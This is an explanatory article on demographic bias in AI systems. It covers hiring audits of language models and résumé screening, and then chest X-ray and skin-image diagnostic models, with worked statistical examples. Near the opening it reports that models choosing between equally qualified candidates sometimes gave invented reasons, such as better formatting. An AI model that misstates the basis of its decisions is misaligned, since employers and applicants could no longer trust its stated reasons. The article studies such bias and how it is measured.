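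When candidates were equally qualified, most models still picked one in more than a tenth of cases, sometimes giving invented reasons such as better formatting. When the models had to choose, they generally selected white men least often, though GPT-5 was close to even and the pattern varied by job. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest race gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues, was also among the least competent models. It declined to choose between equally qualified software engineers only 18% of the time. When one candidate was stronger, about two-thirds of its errors involved picking the weaker one, compared with 7% for the median model. Its large response to names may therefore partly reflect a general sensitivity to details irrelevant to the job.

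## Hiring bias that shows only occupation by occupation

A name-swap audit can find no average gap between men and women even when the model is biased, because penalties against women in some jobs can cancel out penalties against men in others. Several studies found this pattern when they sorted results by occupation, and the largest study of real applications found a similar problem with race. Most of this evidence concerns the third claim, that a skew affects decisions about jobs.

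### How opposite gaps cancel

Suppose an auditor sends a screening program identical applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men for each of two jobs.

| Job | Women advanced | Men advanced | Callback gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 300 (30%) | 400 (40%) | −10 points |
| Nurse | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) | +10 points |
| Both jobs | 700 of 2,000 (35%) | 700 of 2,000 (35%) | 0 |

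The program fails the 80% rule in both jobs, with an impact ratio of 0.75 for women who apply as electricians and for men who apply as nurses. For the two jobs together the ratio is 1. In general,

average gap = Σ w_k g_k,

where g_k is the gap in occupation k and w_k is that occupation's share of the test applications. The auditor chooses the shares, and so partly chooses the result. If four-fifths of the applications were for nursing, the same program would seem to favour women by 6 points. If four-fifths were for electricians' jobs, it would seem to favour men by 6.

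A model can also have a general preference for one sex on top of a pattern that varies by job. Suppose the developer of this program raises women's rate by 10 points in every job. The gap for electricians disappears, the gap for nurses grows to 20 points, and the average becomes +10. The two jobs still differ by 20 points. Most recent name-swap audits report an average gap in favour of women, which is compatible with a penalty for women in particular occupations. An audit needs to report both the average gap and how the gap changes with women's share of the occupation.

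### Writing the résumé, then scoring it

The most detailed evidence comes from *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 16 November 2026. Its researchers had registered their plan two years earlier as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass and colleagues, 2024), which listed four investigators, all at Bocconi University in Milan. The plan named two outcomes: differences between the sexes in the CVs that models write and in how often models pass them. Fixing the outcomes in advance makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking result.

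*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study in which six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, an average of 60 for each model and occupation. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3, GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2. The researchers changed only the applicant's sex in the request, then asked models to score the applicants and suggest a salary.

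The résumés differed before any model scored them. Those written for women put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, then trained a separate program to guess from the remaining text whether the model had been writing for a woman or a man. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The study of Texas teaching applications showed that real applicants' résumés also contain such clues, but here the language models had added them.

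The models gave lower résumé scores to whichever sex was the minority in an occupation. In occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs, women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's. Where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, their scores were higher than men's by about the same amount. Across all 98 occupations combined, the difference was close to zero.

Two things lowered women's scores in mostly male jobs. First, a model could give the same document a lower score when the researchers changed only the stated sex, which is the effect a name-swap audit measures. Second, the wording that models had chosen for women also lowered their scores, and such an audit would miss this. A woman who has a chatbot write her résumé and sends it to an employer that uses one for screening could be disadvantaged at both stages.

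The researchers also simulated a first screen. In occupations that are less than 10% female, women's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's. Whether that gap would breach the 80% rule depends on how selective the employer is. If half of the men passed, 45.2% of the women would, for an impact ratio of 0.90. If only a fifth of the men passed, 15.2% of the women would, and the ratio would be 0.76.

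The differences in suggested pay did not cancel out across occupations in the same way. When the applicant's sex was known, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations where the actual pay gap is especially wide, the difference reached about $186. These differences are small compared with the pay gap in the real labour market, as the management researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré points out in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the study. But an applicant may take the model's figure as a neutral estimate of what the work is worth and ask for less.

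The pay result also depended on how the researchers indicated the applicant's sex. When they used a male or female first name instead of stating the sex, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women than for men in occupations with a wide pay gap, but GPT 5.4 suggested higher pay for women.

### Telling the models to be neutral

A request to be gender-neutral changed the scores very little. An instruction to favour women raised their scores by more than 20% whatever the occupation, according to Carrasco Farré, which is over seven times the penalty it might have been meant to offset. Such an increase can move the average a long way, but women in nursing, who already had an advantage, receive it along with women who apply as electricians.

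Giving the models details of the applicant's education and experience worked better at the writing stage. The models had less to invent, so they wrote more similar résumés for men and women, but the difference in scoring remained. Real applicants usually supply such details, so the experiment's requests without them may overstate how much the writing stage matters in practice.

### Does the pattern come from scarce examples?

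The PNAS results fit the idea of scarcity within a context better than the average name-swap results do. If text about electricians mostly describes men and text about nurses mostly describes women, a model that has learned both patterns might treat an applicant of the less common gender as a worse match. A general prejudice against women would not produce the penalty for men in mostly female jobs.

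But the researchers compared the scores with women's share of the US workforce, and nobody counted how often women electricians appear in the models' training text. The two figures probably rise and fall together, but unfavourable text about women in those occupations could produce the same pattern as scarce text. Testing which explanation is right would require training copies of a model on text that differs only in how often women electricians appear.

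Carrasco Farré calls the models a mirror of the labour market and suggests that the cancelling gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. They may well explain some of the contradictions. The models scored women higher on the Texas applications, which were for teaching jobs, a field where women are the majority in the United States. GPT-3.5 favoured men in an audit of entry-level jobs at large companies, which covers a different mix of work. But the share of women in an occupation cannot explain why GPT-3.5 also gave opposite results on race.

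### India and Mexico

The same pattern by occupation appears in other countries, but the average bias differs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi asked several mid-sized models with publicly available weights to choose between Mr. X and Ms. X for 332,044 job advertisements. The advertisements came from India's National Career Services portal, according to eWeek, and the experiment included more than 40 million simulated decisions. As in the PNAS study, women had lower callback rates in male-dominated occupations and higher rates in occupations associated with women. Most of the models also favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs.

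The link with wages creates another problem that counting callbacks would not reveal. If a model recommended a man for every well-paid post and a woman for every badly paid one, and there were equal numbers of each, the callback gap would be zero, but the women would be in line for much lower pay.

A smaller Mexican experiment tests the effect of the applicant's sex more directly. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) generated more than 14,000 CVs in six occupational categories and had a language model score each one under a man's and a woman's identity, changing only the name and the stated gender. Female candidates for jobs such as truck driver scored higher when presented as men, while male candidates for nursing and primary teaching scored higher when presented as women. Neither the CV's wording nor the candidate's record can explain these differences, since both stayed the same.

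These studies used different models, working languages and national labour markets, and their averages differ. The direction of the gap within occupations has been more consistent, with women at a disadvantage in male-dominated work and men at a disadvantage in work associated with women. It is too early to treat this as a rule for every model. GPT 5.4's reversal on pay shows that even replacing a stated sex with a first name can change the result.

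### Younger women and lower pay

Age can hide a difference between men and women, just as occupation can. Guilbeault and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) had ChatGPT write résumés for invented men and women. According to Stanford University (2025), the résumés described the women as younger and less experienced, and older men received higher ratings, even when the initial information was the same.

Missing years of experience can put a woman at a disadvantage even if the screening program adds no bias of its own. Suppose ChatGPT gives an invented man ten years in a job and an invented woman eight. A program that awards points for experience will rank the man higher, even if it has no information about either person's sex. It applies its rule correctly, but the difference in experience is false. The danger is smaller for a real applicant, who can supply her own dates and check the draft.

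The study also measured the kind of material models learn from. It covered 1.4 million images and videos and nine language models, Walsh reports, and compared the apparent ages of men and women across 3,495 occupational and social categories. Women consistently appeared younger, and the difference was largest in high-status, well-paid occupations. A collection could therefore contain as many women as men but few older women in senior jobs, and a count of women alone would not reveal that scarcity. The link to ChatGPT's résumés is plausible, but the study measured material found online and did not count the examples in ChatGPT's training data.

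An audit of interviews also leaves out pay. In one experiment from 2026, a language model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as better qualified, yet recommended lower pay for her. An employer who looked only at the hiring decisions would conclude that the model favoured women. The salary estimates from Keita and colleagues show a similar pattern, as does the PNAS study, where the average difference in scores was near zero but the average difference in pay was not.

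### Four million real applications

All of these experiments used invented applicants, or invented versions of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani et al., 2026) studied recommendations that real employers received from pymetrics, whose assessments include on-screen games. The company's machine-learning models turn each applicant's results into a label, "recommend" or "do not recommend", which employers use in deciding who advances. These models are classifiers, not generative models, so the findings are not direct evidence about chatbots.

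The study covered 3.4 million people who made 4 million applications for about 1,700 positions at 156 employers in 11 industries. It applied the 80% rule to each position. Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions that failed the rule for their group. Some people applied more than once, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 15%, according to the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. They estimate that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people would have advanced if the models had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most-favoured group, usually white applicants. That is about 1% of all the applications in the data, but these were real people at a real stage of hiring.

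When the researchers pooled every recommendation and treated the vendor as one large employer, the disparity disappeared. They explain that, as with the electricians and nurses, opposite disparities can offset each other in the total. A tool might, for example, often recommend Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

A disparity can also stay hidden in real applications, even if every position disadvantages the same group. In the name-swap audits, equal numbers of men and women apply for each job, but real applicants choose where to apply. The next table shows what can happen when men and women choose differently.

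| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 360 of 600 (60%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 90 of 300 (30%) | 300 of 750 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both positions | 450 of 900 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

In this invented case, Black applicants do worse in both positions, and the program's recommendations for each position fail the 80% rule. The overall rates are equal because most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the program recommends a larger share of applicants of either race. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to compare people who applied for the same position, as a standard check under US employment law does.

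Splitting the data also makes the results less reliable, because small groups can differ widely by chance. Suppose a fair program recommends half of all applicants, and ten people from each of two groups apply for a job. About 56% of the time, the lower group's recommendation rate will be less than 80% of the higher group's, which would look like a violation to an auditor. The positions in the pymetrics data averaged more than 2,300 applications each, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall result, although individual positions may have had few applicants from one group. The PNAS study reduces the problem by grouping its 98 occupations according to how many women work in them.

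The pymetrics results are among the strongest evidence that a skew affects hiring decisions, but they are much weaker evidence about its cause. An impact ratio compares all applicants, so it does not show that the models treated equally able people differently. The disparities could come from scarce examples of Black employees in the training data, biased labels of who is a good worker, or differences in performance on the games. Bommasani and colleagues did not trace the disparities to any of these, so more data from Black applicants might or might not reduce them.

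### One program, many employers

Most US employers that screen applicants with AI rely on the same few vendors. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms. Suppose four employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, a person who applies to all four has a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of being rejected by all of them. If all four use one program that gives the person the same score each time, the chance is 50%. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases.

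The researchers found that the vendor's tools can reject the same people everywhere they apply. The data can show this only for people who applied more than once. There are at most about 600,000 of them, since 3.4 million people submitted 4 million applications.

Language models may have a similar effect even when employers buy them from different companies. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested models for shared biases using multiple-choice questions about hiring. According to the paper, developers use similar training data and post-training methods, so their models may make the same mistakes about the same groups. Before language models, discrimination varied widely from firm to firm, and an applicant rejected by one might do better at another. In the paper's results, the whole system excluded between 12.2% and 21.7% of applicants, depending on the demographic group. These decisions were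 simulated, but they show a harm that auditing one employer at a time would not measure.

### The case against Workday

Some of these questions are now being litigated. Workday, which sells personnel software to large companies, faces claims that its AI hiring tools are discriminatory, according to Yildirim's *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (2026). By November 2026, more than 15,000 job seekers had joined the age-bias case, *Mobley v. Workday*, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

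The two sides still dispute whom the software scored. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. In 2025 it told the court that it could identify an applicant's score if the employer, its customer, agreed. Around the same time, the court said Workday could probably get the data needed to notify the applicants. Eighteen months later, the company says the plaintiffs have obtained no applicant data from its customers.

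The number of people in the case is therefore not the number an algorithm rejected, and it is not evidence for or against bias in the software. A test like the one at pymetrics would need records of the position, the applicant's group and the program's recommendation for each application. Vendors and employers hold those records, and a rejected applicant usually has only the rejection.

### Sorting invented groups into jobs

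A model can also develop a bias without scarce data or an existing stereotype. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had used with people. The model advises the mayor of a fictional city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each group. The model picks an applicant, is told at once whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did.

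The jobs fall into four classes, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as examples. Every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job, but the model does not have this information. All four groups apply every time, so none is scarce. The group names are invented, so the training data should contain no text about which groups make good doctors.

Sorting can arise from a simple strategy. Suppose the adviser keeps hiring from one group for a class of job until a hire fails, then switches to another group. About ten of the 40 vacancies belong to each class. The chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, so the first group chosen would get every job in the class about 35% of the time. In those cases, the adviser would have seen only successes from that group and would have no evidence about the other three.

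Wu and colleagues measured the sorting with a stratification index. Let p_j be the share of a group's hires that fall in job class j. The index is the average, over groups and repeated games, of

2 − H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j.

H(p) is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one. The index therefore runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete sorting, and a group divided evenly between two classes scores 1. Random hiring scores above 0 because a group gets only about ten jobs and chance spreads them unevenly across the classes.

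| Decision-maker | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, asked to reason first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

These models were current in 2025. Within each family, the newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors, and Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's. The researchers suggest that a more capable model generalizes more strongly from early successes and so is less likely to try another group.

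The models might instead have already associated the names with certain jobs, or have favoured applicants by their position in the list. Wu and colleagues checked this by running each game 30 times. If a model associated "Tufa" with doctors, the Tufa would become doctors in most games, but this generally did not happen. The jobs that a group received varied between games about as much for the models as for people, which suggests that they depended on what happened in each game. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning was an exception. Its results were considerably more alike from game to game, so some of its very high index may reflect names or list order.

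Every choice has a 90% chance of success, so any strategy earns 36 points on average, and the models lose no points by sorting the groups into different jobs. But the sorting harms applicants. A Weki who would have made a good doctor never gets the chance, and the adviser gets no evidence of the mistake. The game starts with equal numbers and ends with a record in which some groups are almost absent from some jobs. A company that later trained a model on such a record would have little data on those groups in those jobs because of an earlier model's choices.

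Most changes to the game helped only in part. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made no statistically detectable difference for three of the four models tested. Cutting the chance of success to 10% lowered the index because repeated failures led the models to try other groups, though for most models it stayed above the random level. In a related task about placing refugees in cities, giving the model each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while arbitrary details (hair colour and the shape of a tattoo) lowered it by 0.42. Real résumés contain a great deal of useful information, so the effect in actual hiring may be smaller than in a game where the model is given only each person's group. Many screening programs also score each application separately and get no feedback on how the hire turned out, so they cannot develop bias in this way.

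The most effective change was adding a bonus to the goal. Each hire earned an extra 1/(1 + n) points, where n is the number of people already hired from that group for that class of job, so the first earned one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. Almost every model then spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would, though Gemini still sorted them by job. Asking the models to be fair had much less effect. The bonus does not reduce the number of successful hires in this game because the groups are equally able by design. Wu and colleagues note that it could if success rates differed, for example because one group had less access to education.

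## Missed diagnoses in medical images

Researchers cannot change the sex or race of the patient in a real X-ray while keeping everything else the same, as an auditor can with the name on a job application. Instead, they can train copies of a model on data with different shares of a group, which tests whether underrepresentation causes errors (the second of the four claims). They can also compare a finished model's errors across groups, which reveals a gap but not its cause. Both methods use stored images, so neither shows how often a doctor acted on a model's mistake.

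### Training sets with fewer women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to detect 14 chest diseases in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Women's X-rays made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images. The researchers gave both sexes the same number of cases of each disease, so that only the mix of men and women changed, and ran the experiment on 20 random splits of 48,568 images each. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a higher score to an image with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

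Networks trained only on men were less accurate for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was also true. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, average accuracy for that sex across all the diseases was still significantly lower than with an equal mix. Raising a sex's share from 50% to 100% brought no further significant gain in accuracy for that sex. The pattern also appeared in a second X-ray collection and with two other network designs.

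This is good evidence that scarcity can make a model less accurate for a group. It explains less about models built from these collections, because women supply 43.5% of the NIH images and between 40% and 48% in the two other large US collections. Newer models have also partly replaced the type of network tested, and balancing by sex made little difference in later tests by Alloula and colleagues.

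### Who gets a false all-clear

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of gaps in finished models. The researchers trained one type of network on three collections, separately and combined: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford Hospital (223,648) and the NIH images (112,120). The networks received only the images and predicted, among other labels, whether each image showed "no finding". An ill patient who received that label was counted as underdiagnosed.

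In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was also higher for Hispanic women than for white women. In the Stanford data and the combined set, the rates were again highest for women and young patients.

The size of a group does not predict these results well. In the Boston images, women and Black patients had high rates of missed diagnoses although they made up 48% and 19% of the data, while Asian patients, at only 3%, did not. In the NIH data, by contrast, the rate was highest for men and for patients over 80. That difference may mean little, since the researchers had only 37 relevant test images for the oldest group, and the NIH hospital admits patients whose illnesses it is studying.

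Groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random errors would have raised both, and concluded that the networks were selectively classifying these patients as healthy. However, the same pattern can arise in another way.

### One threshold for every patient

A network gives each image a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the program reports illness. Suppose the threshold is 50 and two groups of patients get these scores.

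| Group | Ill patients' scores | Healthy patients' scores | Ill patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 20, 25, 30, 35, 55 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| B | 25, 45, 55, 65, 75 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 35 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Every score in group B is 20 points lower than its counterpart in group A. The network separates ill patients from healthy ones equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.96, but misses twice as many ill patients in group B. More training images from group B might not help, but lowering the threshold for group B to 30 would remove the difference.

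Scores can shift in this way when illness is more common in one group than in another. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, point out that in the Stanford data, "no finding" applies to 7% of white women over 40 but 21% of Black women under 40. Imagine an unclear image of a kind that is five times as common among healthy patients as among ill ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the patient is healthy are

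5 × 7/93 = 0.38 for the older woman, or a 27% chance, and

5 × 21/79 = 1.33 for the younger woman, or a 57% chance.

A program that clears anyone with more than a 50% chance of being healthy would clear the younger woman and flag the older one, though the two images show the same thing. Its probabilities would be correct, but it would miss every ill patient in the younger group with an image like this. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report figures that fit this account. Among the patients their networks cleared, younger people were less likely to be ill than older people.

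Bernhardt and colleagues also object to the labels, which a program had extracted from radiologists' written reports. In the Stanford data, its "no finding" labels scored as low as 0.76 against radiologists' own annotations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If doctors had overlooked illness more often in one group, the test labels would contain their mistakes, and a fair model that spotted the overlooked illness would appear to produce extra false alarms in that group. This is a serious problem for any audit that relies on such labels, but it does not explain the 2021 results well, because the networks produced fewer false alarms in the neglected group. Different rates of illness between the groups fit the results better. In a second published critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) call for other differences between the groups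 to be taken into account too.

*Diagnosis*, a news article in *The Pathologist* (Lee, 2022), reports the original team's reply. The team accepted several points about prevalence, biased training data and automatic labelling, but maintained that developers must deal with the biases in these datasets before hospitals use such models. In their 2021 paper, they had already argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when illness is rarer in one group. They also gave reasons to distrust separate thresholds for each group: small groups provide too little data to set one accurately, the number of thresholds multiplies as attributes combine, and race has no clear boundaries. Lowering a threshold also means fewer missed illnesses but more false alarms.

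The objection is strong, and it weakens the case that scarcity in the training data explains the missed illnesses. The missed illnesses can still harm patients, because an ill patient whom the program clears may wait longer for care.

### Newer models and larger training sets

Developers build many recent systems by adapting a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to a particular task. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a foundation model called CheXzero, which learned from the Boston X-rays and their written reports, without any disease labels. CheXzero checks for a disease by comparing an image with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picking the closer match.

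On 666 Stanford images labeled by radiologists, CheXzero detected three conditions at least as accurately as three other radiologists. But its rates of missed illness differed more by sex, age and race than theirs did. The better labels address one objection to the 2021 study, though the objection about a single threshold still applies. The race comparison must also rest on few people. If the test images had the same racial mix as the whole Stanford collection, only about 36 came from Black patients.

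CheXzero's largest gaps were between age groups, and a shortage of images does not explain them well. In the Boston data, its underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80, though the two groups had similar numbers of images (25,350 and 29,209). In a Spanish collection, the gap between the sexes exceeded five points for 31 of 48 findings.

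In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gaps come from poorer ranking or from the shared threshold. They took nine public encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder for each of 13 chest findings. Each of the 117 models used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of the positive images in a validation set.

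| Differences between racial groups, 117 models | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUC | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant gap in the share of ill patients caught | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant gap in false alarms | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in false alarms per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |

The group with the fewest false alarms often also had the most missed diagnoses. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model raised false alarms for 28 of 100 white patients and 13 of 100 Hispanic patients. It detected the finding in 70 of 100 white patients who had it, but in only 50 of 100 Hispanic patients who did. The invented scores above show the same pattern. The evidence is firmer for false alarms than for missed diagnoses.

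When Lotfinia and colleagues combined the patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant race gap in AUC. The two hospitals had different racial mixes, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. Within each hospital, the researchers no longer detected a gap, but their test could have missed one. They checked their method by adding random noise to the scores of the smallest group. When this produced a typical AUC gap of about 0.04, the test detected it only a quarter of the time.

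They also tested the effect of representation by training some encoders on the Boston images as they were and others on a subset with equal numbers from five racial categories. Averaged over the two hospitals, the median gap in false alarms was 8.9 per 100 with the ordinary data, 9.6 with the balanced data, and 9.3 with an untrained encoder with random settings. Balancing the data at this early stage did not remove the gap. This result is weaker evidence against balancing the data throughout, because the final classifiers still learned from the ordinary mix. The balanced subset was also much smaller, with 27,880 images instead of 180,300.

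Larger training sets did not clearly narrow the gaps in any of these studies. The 2021 networks that were trained on all three collections (707,626 images) still missed illness most often in women and young patients. The public encoders, some trained on very large general collections, had a median race gap in false alarms of 9.2 per 100, almost the same as the untrained encoder. Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional classifier of similar accuracy on unseen Boston images, but generally larger gaps on images from elsewhere. None of these comparisons changed only the amount of data, so they cannot rule out some benefit from larger training sets.

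In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026) adapted one encoder in three ways, and the most accurate version did not consistently have smaller performance gaps between patient groups. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a brain-scan model with mostly small gaps by age, sex and race. Its main gaps were between scanner manufacturers, and most of its training scans came from Siemens scanners.

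General-purpose chatbots can also interpret radiology cases. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. With a basic prompt, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons. Only the patient's stated race and sex changed, so these gaps do not depend on how illness looks in different groups. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, no significant differences remained.

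### Skin images

The first claim, that a group is scarce in the data, is easiest to establish for dark skin. Dermatology datasets usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) combined the public datasets into a collection of more than 1.1 million images. Types V and VI made up 5.8% of the images (about 64,000), and images of children made up 3.0%. The datasets have grown quickly, but the amount of new information in them has levelled off. Common growths on fair skin make up large parts of the collection, while many rare diseases have few images.

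Testing models on dark skin requires images with reliable diagnoses, which are also scarce. *PASSION for Dermatology* (2024) reports that the Fitzpatrick17k collection contains many duplicates and wrong labels. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), Daneshjou and colleagues assembled 656 images spread evenly across skin tones, with a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis for every lesion. Existing models performed worse on this set than on earlier benchmarks, and both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop.

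The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that fine-tuning on images of this kind reduced the gap between skin tones. This supports the idea that the models had lacked suitable examples. But the new images also differed from the old ones in having biopsy-confirmed labels and including uncommon diseases. The set is also small, and the researchers could test only a few models because most developers do not share theirs.

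The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found that the AUC for diagnosing skin lesions is about 0.07 lower on darker skin. It attributes the gap to imbalanced training data, which is plausible, but the pooled results cannot establish the cause. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant gap by skin type in their eight skin models. But they had only 689 test images of types V and VI, the darkest, so their test would often have missed a gap of 0.07, and the two results are compatible.

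One small experiment suggests that training on equal numbers of images may not make models equally accurate across skin tones. In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, Aggarwal (2021) trained one model on 150 images of lighter skin and another on 150 images of darker skin to distinguish melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. The model trained on lighter skin did better on every measure, according to the review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. With so few images, differences in image quality or case difficulty could explain the result. The same review describes a test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images, in which the chatbot was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma on darker skin. OpenAI has not published the make-up of its training images,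 so the test cannot show what caused the gap.

### How a model recognises race or sex in an image

Chest X-rays show anatomical differences between men and women, so networks can unsurprisingly learn to recognise a patient's sex. Their ability to recognise race is harder to explain. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks predicted patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT scans and 0.81 from mammograms. Radiologists generally cannot do this. Three radiologists whom Yang and colleagues asked to judge race from X-rays did little better than chance.

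Gichoya and colleagues looked for an obvious clue that would explain how the networks recognised race, but found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. The networks still recognised race when the researchers removed the information about bone density or filtered the images until no anatomy was visible. In most cases, one-ninth of the image was enough. This ability may not extend to every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound, models predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, and their race predictions seemed to depend on other differences between the patients.

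To measure how much a diagnostic model has learned about race, researchers freeze the network and train a small classifier to predict race from the numbers the network computes for each image. If the classifier succeeds, those numbers contain information about race, but the model may not use it to diagnose. A model that does use it is taking the kind of shortcut described earlier, as when the program cleared one of two women with identical unclear images and flagged the other only because they differed in age and race.

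In an earlier study with the same lead author, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays with different methods and settings. Models that held more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed illness. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to identify healthy patients, and 0.71 for race when it was to detect fluid around the lungs. Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a counterexample in their network, where the early layers held the least information about race but produced the largest gaps. Demographic information in a model is therefore a warning sign, but an unreliable measure of harm.

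Stronger evidence comes from removing information about the patient's group. One method trains a second network to predict the group from the first network's numbers, and penalises the first network whenever the prediction is correct. In the 2024 study, this and another corrective method nearly closed a 20-point gap between age groups in missed cases of enlarged heart, with little loss of overall accuracy. *Drop the shortcuts* describes a simpler approach, altering the training images at random, which made race harder to detect and reduced the gaps between groups.

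These corrections have a drawback. In the 2024 study, models with smaller gaps in error rates often had larger gaps in calibration, or how closely predicted risk matches actual illness. A predicted risk of 30% could then correspond to different actual risks for a young patient and an old one.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

A correction fits the patients and records of the hospital where the developer made it. "No finding" applies to 39.8% of the Boston images but only 10.0% of the Stanford ones, for example, so a threshold that balances errors in Boston may not do so in Stanford. The group at a disadvantage can also change. In the 2026 tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, the models most often caught the smallest share of illness in Hispanic patients in Boston and in Black patients at Stanford. (The Stanford comparison had no Hispanic group.)

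Yang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by running their Boston models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models that were most accurate in Boston were usually the most accurate elsewhere too, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

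They also trained a model on the Stanford images to identify healthy patients. At Stanford, its underdiagnosis rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. When they applied it to the Boston images, the gap grew to 3.2 points. The change follows from

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (change for women − change for men).

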